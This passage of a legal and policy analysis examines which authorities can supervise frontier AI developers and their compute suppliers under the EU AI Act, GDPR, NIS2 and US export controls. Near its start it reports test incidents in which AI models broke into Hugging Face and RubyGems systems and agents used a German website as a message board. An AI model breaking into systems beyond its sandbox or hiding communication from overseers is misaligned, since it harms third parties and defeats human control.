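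Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who makes a different argument. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. This resembles the effects test in competition law. It has less support in the AI Act, which applies when a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU. A model that breaks into another company's systems has not been supplied in this sense, and the Act's testing exemption has no exception for tests that go wrong. Whether the breach affected the EU market is also debatable, since Hugging Face is American. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

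The Commission has better grounds if the model was already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the incident was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If the tested version was already available in the EU, OpenAI can hardly claim that the test took place before the model reached the market. The duties in Article 55 would then apply, which explicitly cover risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Testing a model's hacking skills without adequate containment could breach the duty to assess and reduce those risks. Bloomberg's sources also say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

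Which versions are available therefore matters, but the Commission would not say which ones Europeans could use, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The release date also matters because providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act.

A wholly new model that nobody outside the company can use is harder to bring under the Act. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so do the incident-reporting commitments in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But a voluntary code cannot give the Commission a power that it lacks under the Act. If the model has never been available in the EU and the developer tests it only internally, the exemption seems to apply,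 and a court would need a good reason to set it aside.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not formally report two other incidents, one involving the software registry RubyGems and one in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that OpenAI may read the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, and adds that it is unclear how serious an incident must be under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not require developers to report future incidents.

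### Training and internal use

Training before release falls under the same exemption, but the Act still addresses it. Notification can come before or during the training run. Under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should also evaluate them before first placing them on the market. Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can ask how the developer trained it, even if the training took place in Texas.

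The developer doesn't need permission to start a training run. The corrective measures in Article 93 concern a provider's compliance, a model's risks and its availability on the market. They don't include an order to stop a training run, although a demand to reduce a risk might in practice change how the developer trains the model's next version.

A developer may also use a finished model inside the company without selling it, for example to write software. Recital 97 excludes such use from the model rules if the internal process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. The first condition is hard to apply to a frontier developer. It is clearly met if engineers use an unreleased model to draft internal reports, and clearly not met if the model filters every request to a chatbot that Europeans use. If the model only generates training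 data for the chatbot's successor, there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

### Compute suppliers have no direct duties

The AI Act places no duties on a company for supplying computing power for a general-purpose model. A Stockholm data-centre landlord or an American cloud company would be responsible under the model rules only if it also provided models, as several large cloud companies do. The developer must protect the model's physical infrastructure, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also makes this point. The duty applies even when the developer rents that infrastructure and doesn't control access to the building.

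The developer therefore needs a contract with its cloud company that lets it meet the AI Office's demands. If the AI Office asks for access to the machines that host the model, the developer must persuade the cloud company to provide it, and the cloud company's refusal could expose the developer to a fine. The developer should negotiate those terms before it rents the machines, when it can still choose another cloud company.

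Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises the developer but has no direct authority over its two suppliers. The suppliers are instead supervised under NIS2, by authorities that have no power over the developer's training. Both regimes cover the security of the Finnish machines. The cloud company is accountable for it to authorities in Poland or Luxembourg, and the developer is accountable to the AI Office once the Act applies to its model.

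### The invented developer, with and without European customers

The outcome depends on what the developer does with its model, and hardly at all on where its offices or machines are.

| What the developer does | Supervision of the model under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sells access in the EU through its own API | AI Office |
| Sells in the EU only through the cloud company's marketplace | AI Office |
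| Trains the model and plans an EU release | AI Office receives the notification; its authority over testing is in dispute |
| Trains half of the model in Finland but never offers it in the EU | None |
| Uses the model only for internal work that is not essential to any product and affects nobody's rights | None |

In the fourth row, a developer that offers the model only to Americans has not placed it on the EU market. Half of the training took place in the EU, but the location of the equipment does not bring a model under the Act. Neither Finland, which hosted that training, nor the AI Office could use the Act's model rules to ask what the model can do.

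To withhold a model from the EU, a developer would have to refuse European accounts on its own API and forbid the cloud company to resell the model to Europeans. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, as long as the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Otherwise, the developer risks being the provider itself. The Act also has a separate rule for AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so an American consultancy that ran the withheld model for a client in Paris might have duties for its own system.

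A developer that has released the model can withdraw it, but this does not cancel past breaches. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after the breach ends if it is ongoing. The developer also remains a provider for any older model it keeps on sale in Europe. The AI Office could keep asking about the older model, but questions about the withheld one would raise the same dispute as questions about testing.

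The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen describes a recall as the Act's most severe measure. When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents in September 2026, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The threat is serious for a developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, but for one that earns 2% there, leaving may cost less than complying. After a developer leaves, the AI Office has no authority over its next model.

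Intruders could still copy the withheld weights from the machines in Finland. The cloud company might then have to report the theft to authorities in Poland or Luxembourg under NIS2, but the AI Act would not require the developer to tell the AI Office that the model existed.

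## How have main-establishment rules worked for large platforms and AI services?

The AI Act's model rules apply wherever a developer has its office, but the office's location helps determine which authority leads enforcement of the GDPR. Many of the companies that now build frontier models have had a lead authority under the GDPR since 2018, the longest record of any main-establishment rule with these companies.

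### Main establishment under the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. A frontier developer is normally the controller of its chatbot users' conversations. A cloud company that stores them for the developer is a processor.

Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Notion of Main Establishment* quotes the definition of a controller's main establishment. It is the company's "central administration in the Union", unless another of its EU establishments decides the purposes and means of processing and has the power to have those decisions carried out, in which case that other establishment is the main one. The authority in the main establishment's country becomes the lead supervisory authority for the company's cross-border processing, and it must consult the authorities of other affected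 countries.

The French authority, CNIL, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, to clarify the definition of a main establishment. In Opinion 04/2024, issued on 13 February 2024, the EDPB concluded that a European headquarters qualifies only if it takes the decisions on data processing and can implement them, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Versus Ireland*. The one-stop shop applies only if there is evidence that one of the company's EU establishments does this. The law firm Wiggin explains that a company that takes all these decisions in California has no main establishment, so any national authority can act against it.

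Companies can't determine their main establishment just by declaring a headquarters. According to a summary on JD Supra, authorities may demand evidence and reject the claim, and a regional headquarters is only a starting point for their assessment.

NIS2 treats the same situation differently. Its operations and headcount tests can still place a company's main establishment in a member state where nobody takes an important decision. The GDPR has a comparable fallback only for processors. A processor with no central administration in the EU has its main establishment where its main processing activities in the EU take place.

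The two laws can therefore give the companies in the invented case different supervisors:

| Company | GDPR | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, with decisions in San Francisco and a sales office in Dublin | No lead authority, on the EDPB's view | Ireland, if the Dublin company sells an API that counts as a cloud service |
| Cloud company, with a Luxembourg office and a Warsaw branch | Probably Luxembourg, as a processor | Poland |

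Under the EDPB's approach, a company whose European office has no real decision-making power does not get a single supervisor, so many authorities may investigate the same conduct. NIS2 nearly always gives a company one supervisor, but the supervisor's staff may find that nobody in the local office can answer their questions.

Appointing a representative doesn't create a lead authority under the GDPR either. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000 and gave it 120 days to comply. According to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*, the company's failings included weak age checks and the late appointment of an EU representative. Appointing one on time would not have prevented Italy from acting, though it might have under NIS2.

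### OpenAI's move from Italian to Irish supervision

Italy's case against OpenAI raised the question of what happens when a company acquires a home authority during an investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of technical faults in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. OpenAI had launched the service the previous November, when it had no establishment in the EU. The Court of Rome's judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), sets out what followed:

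| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | Italy suspends the ban and orders changes to the service |
| 26 January 2024 | Italy notifies OpenAI of formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority tells OpenAI that it recognises the Irish establishment |
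| 2 November 2024 | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |

Italy banned ChatGPT ten days after the faults. The service returned after OpenAI made changes that included letting users refuse the use of their data for training, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*. OpenAI objected that the later fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

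By the time of the fine, the Garante had accepted Ireland as lead authority for only part of the case. It sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered to have ended before 15 February 2024, including the failure to notify the Garante of the data breach and the failure to show a legal basis for training.

The court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a company that creates a main or single establishment during an investigation qualifies for the one-stop shop. Any pending case then passes to the new lead authority, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but decided them nine months after Ireland's recognition.

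The Garante argued that the 2019 opinion covered only continuing breaches, because it describes the issues as arising "mainly" from them. The judge read "mainly" as leaving room for finished breaches too. She also thought that who may hear the case should be decided before how long a breach had lasted, which is part of the merits.

When another country's authority has the lead, national authorities can still handle matters that affect only their own territory, take urgent provisional measures, and act if the lead authority declines the case. None of these exceptions applied in the OpenAI case. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and it divided the costs because the questions were new.

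The Garante could challenge this first-instance judgment only before Italy's Court of Cassation. No challenge appears to be public. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante had already removed the decision from its website.

### Can Ireland punish what happened before?

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take over the allegations, which would mean the annulment did not end the case. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to the Irish authority, which supports that expectation.

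The legal analysis *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes this. It argues that a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, so Ireland may have none over breaches that ended before the establishment existed. If so, the judgment took competence away from the Italian authority without giving it to another. The article applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU establishment and that about a dozen authorities are investigating. On this reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending case by opening a European office a month before the first fine.

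The 2019 opinion says pending proceedings continue before the new lead authority, which suggests the EDPB didn't intend such a gap. OpenAI's duties under the GDPR also existed before its Irish company did, because the regulation covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But the Court of Rome didn't explain where Ireland's competence over past conduct would come from. Only an Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch or a ruling from the Court of Justice would answer the objection.

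The judgment also leaves open whether a company's single establishment in Europe must meet the decisions test in Opinion 04/2024, which the EDPB adopted two days before Ireland's recognition. The court called the Irish company OpenAI's "single establishment" in Europe and didn't ask whether anyone there decided how ChatGPT uses data. The GDPR gives lead status to the authority of a main or single establishment, and the decisions test appears in its definition of main establishment. However, the EDPB's conclusion seems to require evidence of European decision-making in every case. The San Francisco developer in the invented case would therefore have Ireland as its lead authority under the court's approach, but no lead authority under the EDPB's.

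### Ireland's inquiries into X and Grok

In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority (DPC) went to Ireland's High Court over the social network X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI and available through X. X agreed to stop permanently, and the DPC closed the case the next month. According to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok AI*, this was the first time the DPC had used its power to ask the High Court to stop a company's data practices.

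In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company, X's Irish company, over Grok's training data. The DPC describes the subject as public posts by European users that this company controlled. That description does not cover other people's data or xAI's decisions about the training run. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that xAI's purchase of X may have prompted the renewed interest. The last Irish fine against X, in 2020, was €450,000.

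The Data Protection Commission opened a second inquiry in February 2026. PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* reported that users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and that researchers said some of the resulting images appeared to show children. The inquiry covers both the creation of the images and their publication on X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok’s sexualized images*, observed that the European debate had concentrated on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act rather than data protection law. The European Commission had opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January.

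A company with a home authority under one law can therefore still face supervisors under others. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* also lists a British data protection investigation and a French criminal search of X's Paris offices. The one-stop shop limits neither, since Britain is outside the EU and the French case is criminal.

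### Where developers put their European companies

The large American developers have all chosen Ireland for the company that deals with European users. Their terms and privacy notices have named the following companies:

| Developer | Company responsible for European users | Location |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | Dublin |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Dublin |
| Google | Google Ireland Limited | Dublin |
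| Meta | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited | Dublin |
| xAI, for Grok on X | X Internet Unlimited Company | Dublin |
| Mistral AI | Mistral AI, the French parent company | Paris |
| DeepSeek | None in the EU | China |

Naming the Dublin company in a privacy notice doesn't prove that it takes the decisions, and it wouldn't determine the home state under NIS2 if model APIs counted as cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced offices in Paris and Munich. If a developer kept its security decisions and operations in California and employed all its European office staff through one legal entity, Germany would become its home state if it hired more engineers in Munich than it had people in Dublin.

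### How much work falls on Ireland

Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) describes Ireland's DPC as lead authority for many of the world's largest technology companies. By the end of 2025, it had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, all on Meta's companies, TikTok or LinkedIn. The other two were Luxembourg's fine against Amazon and the Netherlands' fine against Uber.

In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. It also finished four large inquiries, which led to €530.77 million in fines, including €530 million from a single decision against TikTok.

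In Arthur Cox's *DPC Annual Report 2025 (Podcast)*, Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle attributes much of the increase in cases to people using chatbots to write their complaints. These complaints often cite a string of legal provisions without making the problem clear to staff. When staff ask for clarification, they may receive a long, evidently machine-written reply within 20 minutes.

Large inquiries take years. The DPC opened the TikTok inquiry in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025. Campaigners filed complaints about the legal basis for Facebook's and Instagram's personalised advertising on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and final decisions came at the end of 2022.

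Fines from Ireland's DPC can take years to collect. They had reached about €4 billion by 2025, but the state had collected only a small fraction of that. Under Irish law, the DPC can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies can appeal first. In 2025, WhatsApp was still contesting its 2021 fine in court.

Courts in other home states can also annul fines. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled the country's €746 million fine against Amazon. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but rejected the fine because the data protection authority hadn't assessed whether the company was negligent.

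### The criticism and the Irish answer

PPC Land argues that the one-stop shop has concentrated power in one country and encouraged companies to establish themselves there. Critics of Ireland often say that its authority is both lenient and overworked. The evidence for leniency is that other authorities several times forced it to raise the fines it first proposed. The length of its inquiries is better evidence of overwork than of leniency, though delay from either cause benefits a company that wants more time.

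American companies also have tax, language and legal reasons to choose Ireland, and most of those in the table above would probably have a Dublin office even without the GDPR. Their choice of Ireland is therefore weak evidence that they were looking for a lenient regulator.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) responds that fines are only part of its work. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, which mostly consisted of voluntary talks with companies before they launched products. The DPC says these talks have significantly improved compliance, and it expects more cases involving AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

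Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek. It made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches in 2024 and 2025, with a median of three per engagement. For 95% of launches, its involvement caused no delay.

Both sides can cite the last figure, since companies may have avoided postponing products by changing them on time, or the DPC may have asked for too little to cause a delay. The DPC chose and published these statistics itself, and they don't show how far companies followed its advice. After the talks, the DPC doesn't certify that a product complies with the GDPR.

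At least one substantial example supports early intervention by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after the DPC intervened. It began that training only in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way for users to object. A fine following an inquiry would have come years after the training. The DPC disclosed similar talks with several global companies about AI agents and related training in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December.

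Moving the work elsewhere would not guarantee faster enforcement. Italy's authority carried out 130 inspections in 2025 against tens of thousands of complaints and reports, according to Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR*. Courts have also overturned fines because the authority missed procedural deadlines.

### Objections, binding decisions and deadlines

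Under the GDPR, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to make a reasoned objection. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) decides the dispute by vote, and the lead authority must follow the result.

EDPB decisions have changed outcomes. In its 2021 WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million. In Meta's 2023 case on data transfers to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. The EDPB required one, and the resulting €1.2 billion fine is the largest under the GDPR so far.

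The procedure is less useful against delay, because other authorities cannot object until the lead authority produces a draft decision. In an emergency, another authority can impose measures in its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for an urgent decision. The EU's General Court held in January 2025 that the EDPB can also require a lead authority to widen its investigation, but that power arises only in a dispute over a draft decision.

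Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets deadlines for cross-border cases to address this. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit its draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It must also share a summary of the main issues early, so that other authorities can disagree before the investigation ends. An authority with too few investigators could meet the deadlines by investigating less. The regulation is already law but applies only from April 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the deadlines work.

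NIS2 has no equivalent of the objection procedure, so the Finnish authority in the invented case would have no right to see a Swedish draft decision about the landlord or object to it.

### The Commission's share of platform supervision

The Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves supervision of most online services to their home regulator, but divides it between that regulator and the European Commission for the largest ones, such as ChatGPT's search function. Once the Commission opens a case against one of the largest services, the home regulator loses its powers over the same conduct.

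Regulators in other countries have more ways to push a slow home regulator than they do under NIS2. If they suspect a breach, they can ask the home regulator to investigate, and it must answer within two months. If it doesn't answer, or its answer is unsatisfactory, the board of national regulators can refer the matter to the Commission.

Central enforcement hasn't been especially quick. The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later, which covered only some of the issues. The Irish TikTok inquiry took longer, but it concerned different conduct, and two cases are too few to compare the systems. A clearer benefit of central enforcement is that X could not have changed its supervisor by moving from Dublin to another member state.

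The DSA also charges providers of the largest services an annual supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act centralises supervision without a comparable fee, so the AI Office has to compete for staff funding within the EU's general budget.

### Google Ireland and the limits on other states

A country that dislikes how the home state supervises a company might pass its own law. Austria did this in 2020. Its law required large communication platforms, whether Austrian or foreign, to provide procedures for reporting illegal content and to publish regular reports on how they handled it. The regulator, KommAustria, decided the law applied to Google Ireland, Meta Platforms Ireland and TikTok, and the three companies challenged this in court.

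The case reached the Court of Justice as *Google Ireland v KommAustria*. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 puts online services under the rules of the member state where the provider is established. Another state can restrict "a given" service for reasons such as public security or consumer protection, but it must normally first ask the home state to act, then notify that state and the Commission.

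On 9 November 2023 the court held that this exception allows only measures against individual services. A law for a whole category of providers doesn't qualify, however serious the problem. The court reasoned that such laws would expose each provider to the rules of every country where it had users, and that a state can't sensibly ask a home state to act against providers it hasn't identified.

This matters for model APIs, because they are online services too. Suppose France required every model API to pass a French safety test before French customers could use it. Under the judgment, France could not apply that law to a developer that sold its API from an Irish company. It might still act against one dangerous API after asking Ireland to do so. If the developer sold directly from San Francisco, the directive would give it no protection, because the home-state principle covers only providers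 established in the EU. (The AI Act might prevent France from adding its own test in either case, since it already harmonises the rules for general-purpose models.)

The judgment has much less effect on physical sites. The directive covers requirements for online services, so Finland's planning and fire-safety rules for a data centre would still apply to a landlord or cloud company based elsewhere.

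### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Frontier developers have a similar incentive to choose when and where to establish themselves, since a small office costs very little compared with a large fine. NIS2 is arguably more exposed to this tactic than the GDPR because it has no rule for pending cases when the main establishment moves. If a developer with a representative in Lisbon opened a Dublin office during a Portuguese investigation, Portugal and Ireland would have to decide between themselves which should finish it.

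Supervision would probably be concentrated in Ireland under NIS2 as well, because there are only a few frontier developers and the American ones already run their European business from Dublin. But a different Irish authority would supervise them, so the DPC's record is weak evidence of how strict that authority would be.

Much of the DPC's overload is specific to data protection. Anyone can complain about how their data is used, and the most common complaint in 2025 was about requests for access to that data, often in disputes with employers. A supervisor of frontier models would receive far fewer complaints about far fewer companies, but it would have difficulty finding people who can judge a model's capabilities.

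The EDPB's test for a main establishment depends on where a company decides how to use Europeans' data, and a large company can give its Dublin office a real role in those decisions. It is much less likely to let that office decide how to train its next model. If the EU applied the test to training decisions, most American developers would have no main establishment, and every member state would be competent to regulate them.

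Personal data can also be divided by country, so Italy could stop OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy while the service continued elsewhere. A state could similarly suspend access to a model API on its territory. But Italy would have no part of a training run to suspend unless some of the machines were in Italy, and if thieves copy a model's weights, the risk extends beyond the country where they did it.

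Speed also matters more for training runs. A fine for misusing data can still change a company's behaviour several years later, because the company usually goes on using data in much the same way. The hypothetical training run lasts only 100 days. Even if an authority opened a case on the first day and met the GDPR's new 15-month deadline, it would produce its draft decision almost a year after the run had ended.

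## Does authority over a compute supplier reach the developers that rent from it?

A cloud company could stop a developer's training run in minutes, without waiting for a regulator's decision. It also knows from the start how many accelerators the developer has ordered and for how long. A state with authority over the cloud company might therefore be able to supervise the developer through it.

NIS2 doesn't extend authority over a cloud provider to the developers that rent from it. An authority can examine the provider's own security and demand reports of its incidents, but none of the provider's duties covers what customers train. The directive's supply-chain duty concerns the companies a provider buys from, not those it sells to. A Polish inspector checking how the cloud company separates its customers' work might come across the San Francisco developer's name and the size of its order,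 but asking what the order was for would go beyond a security inspection.

### Identity checks on large customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are before they move large sums for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government put a similar duty on compute suppliers. It would apply only to customers whose computing exceeded a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the training compute of GPT-4 and reviewing regularly. Above the threshold, the supplier would:

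- record the customer's registered office, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and check them against government registers
- ask what the computing was for and whether the customer would rent it on to others
- watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose
- report customers that fitted a high-risk profile, such as firms on a US trade blacklist or firms that wanted far more computing than the leading models of the day had needed

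The government could also order the supplier to stop serving a customer.

A supplier can apply such a threshold without looking at code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour. The bill for the hypothetical run would show 72 million chip-hours. In that time the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations, though they would actually perform about 10^26. The supplier would know the maximum before the run began, because a customer would have to arrange a rental of 30,000 accelerators with its sales department. For customers who add machines gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

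A customer's total computing use is only a rough guide to the size of its largest model. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computing on the whole project as on the training run.

They also cite banking as a warning. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, both the number of reports and customers' attempts to avoid appearing in them rose sharply.

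### What a supplier can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024. They proposed that suppliers protect models, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off access. This was a concept for debate, not a finished policy, but they also examined what suppliers could do with the data they hold.

| Role | What the supplier holds | What it can infer | What it cannot see |
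|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Records from its cameras, access controls and firewalls | Whether an intruder has got into its own systems | Whether the developer's staff manage their own access rights well |
| Record keeping | Names, payment details, internet addresses, chips rented and hours used | Who the customer claims to be, and the most computing it could have done | The real owner, if the customer hides behind a shell company |
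| Verification | Power use, traffic between machines and, at some suppliers, how busy each chip is | Whether a large job is training or inference, and its approximate size | The model's design, its training data and its test results |
| Enforcement | Control of accounts and machines | Which account to suspend | Which model is running, so it can't block one model and leave the rest |

The verification role depends on the supplier being able to tell training from inference without reading the customer's files. A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of accelerators work at a steady rate and exchange data with each other at regular intervals, with little outside traffic. Inference needs constant outside traffic to receive requests and send answers.

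Programs can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, and their program reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The result may not carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few types of hardware. A 5% error rate is also high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. But a supplier has so few customers of frontier size that its staff could ask about doubtful cases.

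The patterns also change with training methods. Developers now put much of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Those attempts are a form of inference, so a training run may look less distinctive than it did in 2024. No supplier appears to have published a trial of these methods on a frontier-scale cluster.

The supplier can use its billing records to set an upper limit on the size of a job, then narrow the estimate by measuring chip activity. Chips have built-in counters of the instructions they execute, and a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

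An authority would have to test a model to find out what it can do, because these measurements don't show that. Of two runs with the same number of chips, power use and traffic, one could produce a translation model and the other a model that is good at hacking.

A technique called confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area that can certify a fact about the work inside it without revealing anything else. A developer could use this feature to prove that it had run a particular safety test or left out a particular dataset. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated this use in commercial conditions.

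They judge that if the customer is careful, a good supplier's ordinary protections are probably enough against opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against government hackers. They recommend stricter standards for suppliers whose machines can train frontier models. An authority could already demand some of these standards under NIS2, because they concern the supplier's own systems.

### The American customer-identification proposal

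President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American compute suppliers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the department proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics objected that the rules would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and drive customers to foreign competitors.

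The proposal did not cover American customers because its legal basis was the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. A different part of the order required developers in the United States to report their own large runs, but Heim and colleagues pointed out that nobody was required to check those reports. They wanted suppliers to identify domestic customers too.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The department does not appear to have published a final rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation didn't automatically end the identity checks, because they also rested on an order Trump issued in January 2021.

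### Export controls that follow the chips

The United States has gone much further with export controls, which give it authority over suppliers with no American owner, office or customer. The purpose of these controls, though, is to keep computing power from China and other rivals.

A controlled chip remains under American export law after it leaves the United States, so sending it on to a third country, or transferring it to another user in the destination country, may require a licence. The "foreign direct product rule" extends this to certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that such a chip stays under American control even when it is built into a foreign-made server. A Finnish company that owns a data centre with Nvidia accelerators made in Taiwan can therefore have duties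 under American export law. Jurisdiction here depends on the origin of the technology, not on establishment, market, location or ownership.

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid these controls by renting computing power. From October 2023, exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there served Chinese customers.

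The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop this. The rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, but the public can comment until January and the Bureau may still revise it.

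The main restriction concerns data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to restricted customers. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anyone sending covered chips needs a licence if they know, or are aware it is highly probable, that the chips are going to such a data centre.

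The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the score is

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

and 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 accelerators. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for Nvidia's H100, citing TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would need more than a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the American rule covers customers far below the frontier.

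The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts renting enough of them to a restricted customer, its owner or operator must obtain an American licence. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep renting to them.

These provisions bring Egan and Heim's customer checks into law for one purpose. The Bureau expects chip sellers to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also needed when customers use remote access to train or supply models for entities in the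 restricted countries. A supplier may therefore have to ask where its customer's model will go, which is closer to supervising a developer than anything in NIS2.

### How Washington enforces its rules abroad

The Bureau's power over a data centre in Malaysia comes mainly from its control of the chip supply. The data centre will want newer chips in a few years, and the Bureau can stop it from getting them by putting the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Under the new rule, chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil already need a licence, unless they are for a company with an American headquarters or parent and the seller files monthly reports.

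This pressure seems to affect conduct well beyond what the rule directly requires. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Nvidia reportedly no longer sells to buyers that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

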